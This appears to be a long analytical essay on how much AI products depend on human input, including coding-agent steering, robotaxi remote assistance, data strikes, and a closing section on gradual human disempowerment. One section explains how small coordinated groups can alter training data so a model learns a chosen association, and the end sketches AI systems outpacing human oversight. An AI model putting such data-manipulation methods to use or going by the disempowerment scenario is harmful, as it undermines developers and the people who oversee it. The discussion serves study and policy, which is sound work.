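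The model assumes that errors are independent, that a single uncaught error ruins the task, and that people never introduce errors. If the agent corrects some of its own mistakes, p is the rate of those that remain. The model also assumes that people only catch errors, although the most common reason Claude Code stopped was to offer a choice. Suppose a 20-step task with the lower error rate also depends on two preferences that only the user knows, and the agent guesses each correctly 70% of the time. The chance of success without the person then falls from 90% to 44%. A more capable agent might guess somewhat more accurately, but it would still be guessing whether this user prefers the cheaper hotel or the quieter one.

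### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies keep people available for a similar purpose. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, such as cones that may or may not close a lane, its software can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the software keeps driving the car.

In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 3,000 were driving at once and every assistant were constantly busy, each vehicle could get help for at most 2.3% of the time, or about 84 seconds an hour. Some vehicles are always parked or charging, so the limit for those on the road is higher.

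This ratio doesn't measure how often the cars ask for help. Cruise, a competitor that General Motors has since shut down, said in November 2023 that its driverless cars requested help about every four to five miles and that assistants were involved for 2–4% of the driving time. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said the cars often asked before they were certain to need help, and many resolved the situation before a person had looked at it. The number of requests therefore overstated the need for help, much as a count of interruptions overstates how much help coding agents need.

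Waymo's ratio of one assistant per 43 vehicles isn't strictly comparable to Cruise's, although it looks like a large improvement. Waymo's figure covers its whole fleet, including parked cars, and the companies drove in different places and used assistants in different ways. A better comparison would use requests per mile, the share of requests that needed a person's answer, and how long the answer took.

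Locking the assistants out on public roads would be dangerous, but a company can record what the car would have done without an answer and compare it with what the assistant recommended. Where they differ, engineers can simulate both. If assistants nearly always confirm the car's plan in a certain kind of situation, the company could stop asking for confirmation there.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 came close to a real withdrawal test. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the software sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm, and the outage produced so many requests at once that answers were delayed. Some cars waited in the road and added to traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city.

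Average staffing figures can't show this kind of dependence. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds to answer. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour at random times, about 17 assistants can handle them all. But if 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, 70 assistants need almost five minutes to answer them all. After the outage, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early operations and was now refining them. It also said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

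## Combining the measurements for one system

The tests for each channel use different products, tasks and scales. To compare the results, a tester has to run all the tests on one system with one set of tasks.

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that repairs and extends its customers' programs and handles 10 million tasks a year. All figures for this assistant are invented. The tester draws 100 real tasks from the records, runs the assistant on the same 100 under each condition, and counts the results that pass a hidden check. With every input in place, the assistant succeeds at 80 tasks today. After a year in service, the same model succeeds at 78 because the customers' software has changed. The company's next model succeeds at 88.

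Each cell below gives the withdrawal effect, the replacement cost per task, and the people who could withhold the input. One-off costs are divided by the number of tasks in a year, so a one-off cost of $7 million appears as $0.70.

| Channel | Within a day | Within a year, same model | In the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writing | 8%; $0.01; owners of websites with software documentation | 21%; $0.60; people who write and discuss software | 5%; $0.05; the same people, and archives that license their text |
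| Paid training work | 0%; nothing; contract programmers | 0%; nothing; contract programmers | 15%; $0.70; contract programmers and the firms that recruit them |
| Steering | 38%; $12; customers' programmers | 41%; $8; customers' programmers | 3%; $0.10; customers who allow training on their sessions |
| User corrections | 0%; nothing; all users | 4%; $0.08; all users | 6%; $0.15; users who allow training on their sessions |

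For the first column, the tester removes an input and runs the tasks straight away. With a search index frozen at the training cutoff, the assistant succeeds at 74 tasks, so new writing has a withdrawal effect of 6 / 80, or 8%. With no search, it succeeds at 72, because two more tasks depend on older pages.

A tester can fill in the second column without waiting a year. The tester takes a model that has been on sale for a year and runs today's tasks with a year-old index, with year-old standing instructions, or on a copy of the model that stopped learning from users a year ago. For the third column, the developer leaves one channel out of training. The next model would still use search and steering, and a new first column would measure its dependence on them. The third column is the least certain because the developer can afford these training runs only for small models.

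The withdrawal effect and the replacement cost in a cell can move in opposite directions. If the customers' programmers stop steering the assistant, an outside programmer at $60 an hour at first needs 12 minutes per task to restore the score. A year later the outsider knows the customers' programs and needs eight minutes, so the replacement cost has fallen by a third, while the withdrawal effect has risen from 38% to 41%. For new writing, the replacement cost rises over time. If websites block the assistant, the company can use saved copies of their pages at first, but after a year without new pages it would have to pay people to work out how other companies' software had changed.

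The third entry should also give the number of people who can supply the input. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* points out that one person's effect shrinks as the pool of contributors grows, but that a specialised field may have only ten real experts.

### Removing channels together

The table removes one channel at a time, so its cells can't be added up. Within a day, only search and steering matter for this assistant, and four runs of the 100 tasks cover every combination:

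| | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| With steering | 80 | 72 |
| Without steering | 50 | 38 |

Losing search costs 8 tasks and losing steering costs 30, which makes 38. Losing both costs 42.

The extra 4 arise because search and steering can sometimes replace each other. Suppose a software library's developers renamed a function last month. The assistant can find the new name on the web, or the programmer can mention it. The task fails only if both search and steering are missing, so it doesn't count as a loss in either separate test.

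Other tasks need both inputs. A programmer might have to say which payment service the company uses before the assistant can look up that service's current documentation. As in the charity's case, adding the separate losses counts such a task twice. If 7 tasks fail only when both inputs are removed and 3 tasks need both, the joint loss is 8 + 30 + 7 − 3 = 42. The extra 4 is the difference between those two counts, so at least four tasks fail only when both inputs are removed, provided that removing help never rescues a task. The number of each kind can be counted from the records of individual tasks.

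With 100 tasks, the extra 4 could also be chance. If the 7 and 3 are typical, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10, and ruling out zero would take about 240 tasks. Using different tasks in each condition would raise that to about 2,000 per condition, which is a good reason to reuse the same ones. Agents also vary from run to run, so both task counts are minimums.

The third column is harder to fill in, because four channels make 16 combinations and each needs its own training run. A developer could start with paid training work and user corrections. Both supply judgements about answers, so each may look dispensable while the other remains.

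### How far the answer can move

Even the 38% for steering holds only for particular tasks, users and baselines. Of the 100 tasks, 60 are routine repairs, where the assistant succeeds 90% of the time with steering and 70% without. The other 40 are open-ended additions, where it succeeds 65% of the time with steering and 20% without.

| What the tester changes | With steering | Without | Withdrawal effect |
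|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| 90% of tasks are routine | 87.5% | 65% | 26% |
| 30% of tasks are routine | 72.5% | 35% | 52% |
| Only beginners steer | 62% | 50% | 19% |
| Only experts steer | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| Users can't interrupt but still answer questions | 80% | 70% | 13% |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison of people alone, AI alone, and both together, and warns about the same choices. Long, ambiguous tasks favour people and AI working together, while well-defined ones favour AI alone. The paper advises testers to decide in advance what people may do during a task, and to state how skilled those people are.

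A result needs two ranges, one for chance and one for the tester's choices. Removing steering made 30 of the 80 successful tasks fail, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 48% for chance. Running more tasks would narrow that interval but not the second range, which covers the different choices a tester could reasonably make and runs from 13% to 52% in the table.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress has both kinds of range. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 mentioned earlier comes from different ways of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a narrower 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the main estimate of 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'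 models.

A single percentage for how much "AI" depends on people would have to average over all of these measurements. The twelve withdrawal effects for the coding assistant average 12%, but nothing that could happen to the company would cause a 12% loss. If people stopped setting tasks altogether, the loss would be 100%. Averaging over different systems would also require a rule for how much weight to give a coding assistant relative to a robotaxi, and the choice of rule would largely determine the result.

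### Repeating the measurement

Trends in ordinary usage data reflect both changes in the system and changes in who uses it and for what. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of work on Claude's website in which people worked with the model, rather than handing the task over, fell from 57% to 52% in a year. The model may have needed less help, or people may have brought it simpler jobs. Tasks do change within a year. In the study of Claude Code sessions described earlier, Anthropic estimates that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

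Suppose the tester measures the coding assistant's steering again with next year's model. The assistant now succeeds on 95% of routine tasks with steering and 82% without it, and on 75% of open-ended tasks with steering and 35% without it. Customers also give it more ambitious work than before, and only 30% of their tasks are now routine.

| Mix of tasks | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
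| Each year's own | 38% | 39% |
| First year's (60% routine) | 38% | 27% |
| Second year's (30% routine) | 52% | 39% |

With either mix held fixed, the withdrawal effect falls by more than ten percentage points, so the assistant has become more independent at the same work. The raw figures suggest no change because customers now give it harder work, which leaves them as exposed as before. The tester should publish all three rows, since the fixed-mix rows describe the system and the first row describes the company's actual situation.

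Holding the mix fixed requires sorting conversations into categories. The *Economic Index Report* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies them by the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude has, whether it succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal. Skill, complexity and purpose would be suitable categories, but autonomy and success would not, because they are part of what the test is meant to measure.

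Several other things have to stay the same between rounds:

- Part of the task set should carry over, and the tester should keep it private. New tasks replace those that every model now solves.
- Last year's model should attempt the new tasks too, if the company still offers it.
- The people who steer should have comparable skill. Chan and colleagues note that human performance is harder to reproduce than a model's.
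- If a model judges the results, the new judge should score last year's results again.

### What outsiders can obtain

Anyone with an account can estimate most of the first column by turning off search, if the product allows it, and leaving the agent's questions unanswered. They can estimate the second column as long as the developer still sells an old version. Outsiders can find advertised pay rates for expert trainers, but not how many hours a developer bought. For the third column, they can only experiment on small open models and hope the results carry over.

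System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, don't fill these gaps. For example, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview lists "human preference and tool-use data" among the training material without giving amounts.

European law requires somewhat more. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). According to Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*, failing to publish the summary for a new model by August 2, 2026 can lead to a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

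| Input | What the template asks for | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One of three size bands, and the latest collection date | How much of it is human and recent |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | The effect of leaving them out |
| User conversations | Whether the developer trained on them | How many, and from what share of users |
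| Synthetic data, including AI feedback | Whether the developer used it, and which models produced it | Its share of the total |
| Paid human labels and feedback | A description in the developer's own words | Hours, prices and effect |

The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. The list of domains is the most useful part because it identifies some of the people who hold the input. The template covers only training, not the pages a system looks up while answering or what users contribute during a task.

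Steering has received more attention in AI research than in other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the first of these. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

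People are still involved in this 26% of the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the definition of "leads", under which a person still supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. They also point out that OpenAI's figures for how often successful tasks needed an intervention don't distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who merely saw that it had failed. OpenAI adds that these figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may well be the ones where people's judgement matters most.

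Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, computing as a share of research spending, and a list of what AI systems may do without approval. The metric that comes closest to a withdrawal test compares how well people, AI and joint teams perform. Developers have little reason to volunteer this comparison, because it undermines the marketing of agents if joint teams do much better and may alarm the public if AI does better alone.

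Giving outside evaluators access helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they can publish what they see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was redacting information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe which evidence they affected. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

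### Figures that would fill the table

Seven disclosures would be enough for an outsider to estimate the withdrawal effects, and some of the replacement costs, for a real product:

| What the developer would publish | Cell |
|---|---|
| Success rates with live search, with an index frozen at the training cutoff, and without search | New writing, one day |
| The same rates for a model a year after its release | New writing, one year |
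| The amount of human text added since the last model, and the score of a small model trained without it | New writing, next model |
| Paid human hours by type of work, the average price, and the score of a small model trained with AI labels instead | Paid training work, next model |
| Success rates with people steering and with people locked out, and the minutes of steering per task, at release and a year later | Steering, one day and one year |
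| Scores of a copy that keeps learning from users and of a frozen copy | User corrections, one year |
| The number of user sessions in the training data, and the scores of small models trained without the steering records and without the corrections | Steering and user corrections, next model |

To fill the remaining cells, the developer only has to state that it doesn't retrain the model between releases, or give the dates on which it did. The developer should also publish the success rate with both search and steering removed.

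The success rates reveal little about how a developer trains its models, so developers seem to have little commercial reason to keep them secret. Hours, prices and amounts of text are more sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, and that the public could see totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but an industry total can't fill a cell for one product, so an auditor would have to see the company's own numbers. The auditor should also choose the tasks, because a developer that picked them could report almost any steering figure from 22% (using only routine repairs) to 69% (using only open-ended additions) without misreporting any results.

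## What bargaining power the suppliers of human input have

Withdrawal effects and replacement costs together limit what a group of contributors can demand from an AI company. As with the charity's bookkeeper, the limit is the company's loss or the price of a substitute, whichever is smaller. But a group also has to spend time and money on acting together:

most a group can gain = the smaller of (loss from withdrawal, replacement cost) − cost of organising

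Suppose a group of websites blocks a developer, and losing their material would cost the developer $50 million in sales. If the developer can prevent that loss by spending $5 million on other data, the websites can charge at most $5 million for access. If they spend $1 million finding one another and keeping members from making separate deals, they can gain at most $4 million.

Substitutes may be incomplete or slow. If a $1 million purchase repairs 96% of the damage and leaves a loss of $2 million, the most the websites can claim falls to the developer's total cost of $3 million. If the only substitute is the $5 million of data, but it takes six months to arrive and the developer loses $1 million a month while waiting, the limit rises to $11 million.

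The table applies the test to the coding assistant from the previous section, which handles 10 million tasks a year. The sizes of the groups and the $10 the company earns from each successful task are invented.

| Group | Loss if it withdraws | Cost of replacing it | Most it can claim | Members | Claim per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who write about software (one year) | $16 million | $6 million | $6 million | 200,000 | $30 |
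| Contract programmers who train the next model | $13 million | $7 million | $7 million | 500 | $14,000 |
| Customers' programmers who steer (one year) | $32 million | $80 million | $32 million | 50,000 | $640 |
| Users whose corrections help train the next model | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 25,000 | $60 |

If organising costs $40 a member, the writers would lose money on it, while the contract programmers would hardly notice the expense. The programmers who steer the assistant have the largest claim, but they can't withhold their steering without harming their own work, so they have power mainly as customers.

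### Withholding data or giving it to a competitor

*Data Leverage*, a 2021 paper by Vincent, Li and colleagues, describes three ways people can put pressure on a company that depends on their data. They can withhold or delete the data (a data strike), give it to a competitor (conscious data contribution), or manipulate it so that the company's system works worse or differently.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes and boycotts against a film recommender system trained on a million ratings from 6,040 people. Strikers deleted their ratings but kept using the service, which then ranked films for them by average rating. Boycotters left altogether. The researchers scored the system by the share of films people had liked that it placed among its top picks for them.

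With everyone taking part, the film recommender scored 77.4%. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, and a boycott by the same share lowered it to 53.9%. Giving everyone the same ranking, based on average ratings, would have lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalization. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reported the strike's effect as a 50% cut in accuracy, although the score fell by only 0.9%. Even this small difference can be worth a lot of money, since Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalization is worth $1 billion to Netflix.

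With 20 million ratings, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalization, but most of that loss fell on the strikers. Non-strikers lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset, because the remaining ratings contained much the same patterns. A strike would have needed 77% of users to hurt non-strikers as much as in the smaller dataset. A chatbot's general knowledge comes almost entirely from people other than the user, so the loss to non-strikers is the better guide to what a strike could do to it.

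Strikes worsened recommendations more for users who resembled the strikers. When half of the horror fans struck, the score fell by 0.24% for the other horror fans and 0.03% for everyone else. However, a strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for the remaining artists, so effects this small may partly be noise.

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated users who give their data to a small competitor. They measured how far the competitor catches up:

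progress = (competitor's score − baseline) / (large company's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a system with almost no data. If the baseline is 50%, the large company scores 100% and the competitor scores 70%, then the competitor has closed 40% of the gap. The table shows the smallest tested share of contributors that was enough for each level of progress. For the last two tasks, the share is of the data rather than of contributors, because their datasets don't identify users.

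| Task | Half of the gap | 80% of the gap | 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest posts | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Recognizing objects in images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The first data a company gets improves its system far more than data it gets later, so users can help a small company much more easily than they can hurt a large one. When 30% of users also deleted their data from the large company, the deletions closed at most another 5% of the gap between the two companies.

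All four tasks used models that are cheap to train. A company competing with OpenAI would also need billions of dollars' worth of computing, which users can't contribute. Giving data to a competitor also doesn't make the large company's product worse, so the large company loses money only if customers leave. Strikers can return once the company makes concessions, but people who have given their data to a competitor can't take it back from a trained model, so they can bargain only with contributions they haven't yet made.

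Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (March 2026) argues that switching between AI products has become easier. Conversations with chatbots are mostly text that people can export, and a capable agent can help move whatever a company tries to lock in. Vincent adds that switching could become hard again if AI products merge with social networks, where people stay because their friends do.

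### How small a group can be

A data strike needs many people because it has to outweigh everyone who keeps supplying data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups with a narrower goal. Their members coordinate changes to their own data so that a company's model learns one particular association. For example, freelancers might want a platform to link a certain feature of their résumés with a skill.

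When a group of data suppliers tries to teach a model to associate a feature with an outcome the group chooses, there is a proven upper bound on the share of the data it needs. Only other data with the same feature can counteract the group's data, so the required share is roughly proportional to how common the feature already is. For a 90% success rate against a model that learns the data perfectly, 1% of the data is always enough if one record in 1,000 already has the feature. If one in 100 has it, the bound rises to about 9%. The group can be smaller still if the existing data only weakly contradicts the association it wants. A badly trained model makes the task harder, because it may fail to learn the association.

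Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. Fewer than 100 coordinated résumés were enough for near-perfect success when members could change both the résumés and the skill labels, but members needed a few hundred when they could change only the résumés.

In real groups, some members make mistakes when they try to follow the plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that these mistakes can matter a great deal, so an organiser may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups that act at once. Each group can calculate a bound on its success while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

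These results show that a small group can influence one output, but not that it can make a company pay. The rest of the model works as before, and the company may be able to find and remove a few hundred records for much less than the group wants. The freelancers would gain the better classification itself, for as long as it lasted.

### Scarce data and scarce judgement

In the *Short Guide*, Vincent argues that as training sets have grown, power has moved from the mass of contributors to people who hold rare data or can judge specialised work. Companies now sell one general model to many professions and need to know how well it performs in each. If developers replace public data with licensed or synthetic data, Vincent expects power to move towards whatever is still scarce.

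The weakness of ordinary contributors is easy to exaggerate, though. In the newsletter *Data Leverage*, Vincent discusses Meta's argument that one book adds only 0.06% to a model's benchmark score, which is "no different from noise". That may be true of almost every book, but as with the two websites that carried the strike notice, it doesn't show what would happen if Meta lost all the books.

The claim about specialised judgement is harder to test, but Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some relevant figures. Mercor chose 29 sets of tests for AI agents and used a language model to match each test question with tasks from a US government list of occupations. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it.

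| | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 208 | 923 | 23% |
| All tasks | 924 | 18,797 | 5% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 29 | 36 | 81% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 | 13% |
| Education and library occupations | 9 | 62 | 15% |

An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

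Mercor sells expert evaluation, so it benefits if people think there is too little of it. The way it selected tests also lowers its coverage figures. It left out tests that leading models already pass and tests that only ask questions, capped the number of tests per group of occupations, and included hardly any private tests except its own. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list understates coverage by an unknown amount. Its finding that tests for agents concentrate on software engineering is more reliable, because *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a separate study that found the same thing.

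When an occupation's tasks have few AI tests, that doesn't necessarily give anyone bargaining power. Legal secretaries' tasks have hardly any tests and lawyers' tasks have plenty, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree. Test coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation, which suggests that developers start with the largest markets. Being among the few people who could write the missing tests doesn't help a legal secretary if no developer wants to buy them, and a developer that does can choose among many thousands of legal secretaries.

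Vincent's argument holds in a particular field only if the developer expects to lose money without the judgement and few people can supply it. The map measures neither condition. Some experts get high rates for training work, which fits the argument better, but these are mostly set in individual contracts, and the developer keeps the work. Once a specialist has delivered 200 test cases, the developer can reuse them until models pass them all, so the specialist's bargaining power then depends on the next 200.

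### Publishers

Publishers began blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, in large numbers in mid-2023. They usually do this in robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away but can't stop them. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what a developer would lose by obeying. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without the websites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which supplied 8% of the original collection.

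| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Without websites that block AI crawlers | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The publishers' withdrawal effect on general knowledge was about zero. Other sites had republished much of what the blocked publishers wrote. Passages that also appear on the New York Times site turned up in 0.35% of the documents in the full collection and 0.27% after filtering. Facts spread even more easily than wording, since anyone can report what a newspaper has found.

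Medicine was an exception, since a model that Fan and colleagues gave blocked medical pages late in its training did better on medical knowledge than one that never saw them. Models trained without the blocked sites were also worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately altered claims. Specialist publishers may therefore have real bargaining power, although the loss might differ in a model hundreds of times larger. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers applied current blocks to pages collected in earlier years, so training without the blocked sites is at least feasible.

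Yet AI companies pay publishers large sums. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In July 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times at least $20 million a year. Given Fan and colleagues' results, the companies are probably not paying mainly for better general knowledge. The agreements also cover the use of current articles to answer questions, where the search tests found large withdrawal effects, and they reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Without separate prices, outsiders can't tell how much the companies are paying for the data itself.

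Copyright law explains the largest payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Nobody had withheld any books, and Anthropic's models got no worse. A judge had ruled that training on legally bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic could still be liable for downloading pirated copies. If buying and scanning a used copy costs $20, Anthropic could have obtained the same books for about $10 million. It agreed to pay 150 times as much because US law allows damages far above the price of a book.

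Charging for access is closer to a real test of withholding. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let some publishers set a price per page. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., said later that year that blocking crawlers had led AI companies to negotiate, and People Inc. made an agreement with Microsoft. This is some of the best evidence that withholding can lead to payment, though it comes from a seller and doesn't show that blocking had made any AI product worse. Publishers had less power over Google, which at the time used the same crawler for ordinary search and for its AI summaries, so a publisher that blocked it would have disappeared from search results.

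The people who write the material may get none of this money, and in two disputes only the website's owner could withhold their writing. In June 2023 volunteers closed thousands of Reddit forums to protest new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit kept the charges, and eight months later Reuters reported a licensing deal with Google worth about $60 million a year. In May 2024 some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their answers after the site agreed to supply content to OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

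### Data workers

Paid trainers and graders control their own work, but employers can often replace them. In November 2025, several news outlets reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta that paid about 5,000 contractors $21 an hour, and had invited them to join a very similar one for $16. If enough of them accepted, Mercor could staff the new project for less than it would have paid to keep the group at the old rate.

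Organising has had some success. In January 2023, after a public campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, workers who rated Google's search results for a contractor got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. Concern for Google's reputation is a more likely reason for the raise than the loss of their work, since they hadn't stopped working and there was no sign that search had suffered. In September 2025 Wired reported that another contractor, GlobalLogic, had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Some of them said the layoffs were retaliation for complaints about pay and conditions.

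In May 2023, according to Time, more than 150 workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. They had moderated content or labelled data for products such as Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. Former Facebook moderators also sued Meta in Kenya, and in September 2024 an appeal court let their cases proceed. By then Meta had moved the work to other contractors, including one in Ghana. The lawsuits may bring compensation under labour law, but moving the work left the moderators with less to gain by refusing to do it.

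None of these cases involved scarce experts stopping work together. Five hundred specialists could do more damage by stopping work than 5,000 generalists, but they work from home for competing firms, often under confidentiality agreements, and may not know one another's names. This makes even a small group harder to organise.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign, which asked people to cancel ChatGPT, drew wide attention in early 2026 after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department. The *Short Guide* reports that by March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, and that use of Anthropic's Claude seemed to be surging. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, an opinion piece supporting the boycott, argued that boycotts succeed when switching brands is easy, and appealed to readers as paying subscribers.

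Even if all 1.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week a year earlier. If they were typical users, losing their feedback would increase the sampling error in OpenAI's data by about 0.15%, too little to notice. The boycott could hurt OpenAI only through lost subscriptions and damage to its reputation. Some participants presumably also gave Anthropic new conversations to train on, but no one has published a figure for how much these helped.

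Within days, OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. But employees and the press were also criticizing the agreement, so it is unknown how much the boycott contributed to the change.

### Treating data as labour

Most individual users have almost no bargaining power, which is one reason some scholars want to treat their data as labour, as Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). Companies treat data as something they create by observing people, which ignores users' part in producing it and gives users little reason to produce better data. Companies that benefit from free data have no interest in changing this, so the paper calls for "countervailing power" from competition, regulation or a data labour movement (quoted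 in The Living Library's *Social media users of the world unite*).

Kim and Vincent make a more modest claim in *Are We Horses?* (2026). According to Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, they argue that companies treat users' data like horse manure, a by-product anyone may pick up. They call everyday clicking and scrolling "a thin form of labor" and want fairer terms, supported by data unions, data strikes and stronger rights to move data elsewhere.

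*Is Data Labor?* argues that labour law exists mainly because individual workers bargain from a weak position, and that internet users do too. Almost everyone has to use the internet, a platform can easily do without any one user, and the user can't control what the company later does with the data. Using a website doesn't feel like work, and the article accepts that people ordinarily connect work with effort and importance. Few would say that a professor who types a search query works for the search engine as well as for her university. But if labour law is mainly a response to weak bargaining power, rules that support unions and strikes could make sense for data even if producing it takes no effort.

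Critics can reasonably answer the claim that users get nothing for their data by pointing to the free service they receive. But that doesn't show the exchange is fair, because the company alone sets the terms. Users who pay for a subscription and still supply training data have a stronger complaint.

A practical objection is that the payments would be tiny. The coding assistant's users could claim at most $60 each, and less after the cost of organising. Paying for every contribution could also attract people who submit machine-written text to collect the fee. Supporters can reply that a minimum wage doesn't depend on what each worker could have won alone, and that a union can bargain for privacy or limits on military use instead of money. This is a good argument for regulation, but it relies on political support rather than on companies' need for the data.

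Law can also change how much power contributors have. Vincent and Hecht mention a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete facial recognition data and the model trained on it. If every contributor could demand this, someone whose single page had added nothing to a model could threaten to make the developer pay for another full training run. Legislators who want contributors to have some power, but less than this, might prefer a right to payment or a right to be left out of the next model.

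## Whether people lose influence as less of their work is needed

Writers who block a crawler, or contract programmers who turn down a project, put pressure on one AI company. Most people also have broader influence, because companies and governments need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over enough of people's work, they could lose this influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

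*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as less of their work is needed. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument and takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

### The argument step by step

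1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on income tax gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, and a company that is short of engineers treats them well.
2. AI systems become able to do most of people's work at a lower cost.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use these systems. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does better loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that does so falls behind its rivals.
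4. Institutions therefore gain less from treating people well.
5. Votes, laws and property can't make up for this indefinitely, because people with little economic weight find it harder to defend them.

People could lose influence without any AI system disobeying anyone. For example, a ministry might close a training college because its graduates no longer find work, which would be sensible if one considers only the budget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the outcome permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence, so depending on AI isn't enough by itself.

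One objection is that companies need people as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, as Kulveit and colleagues note, but most consumers can spend only because they earn wages. Drago and Laine argue that companies could instead sell to one another, to governments and to the rich. For example, a robot maker could supply a mine that supplies a chip factory, while hardly any households buy anything.

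The two works differ on who would gain. Drago and Laine expect power to go to governments, AI companies and people who already own a lot of capital, because they could buy skilled work without attracting skilled people. A gifted founder with no money could no longer beat a rich competitor, so today's inequalities would become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners may lose control, as AI systems make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to follow. They also give more weight to culture. If AI systems write most of the news and become many people's closest companions, they can change what people want from their governments.

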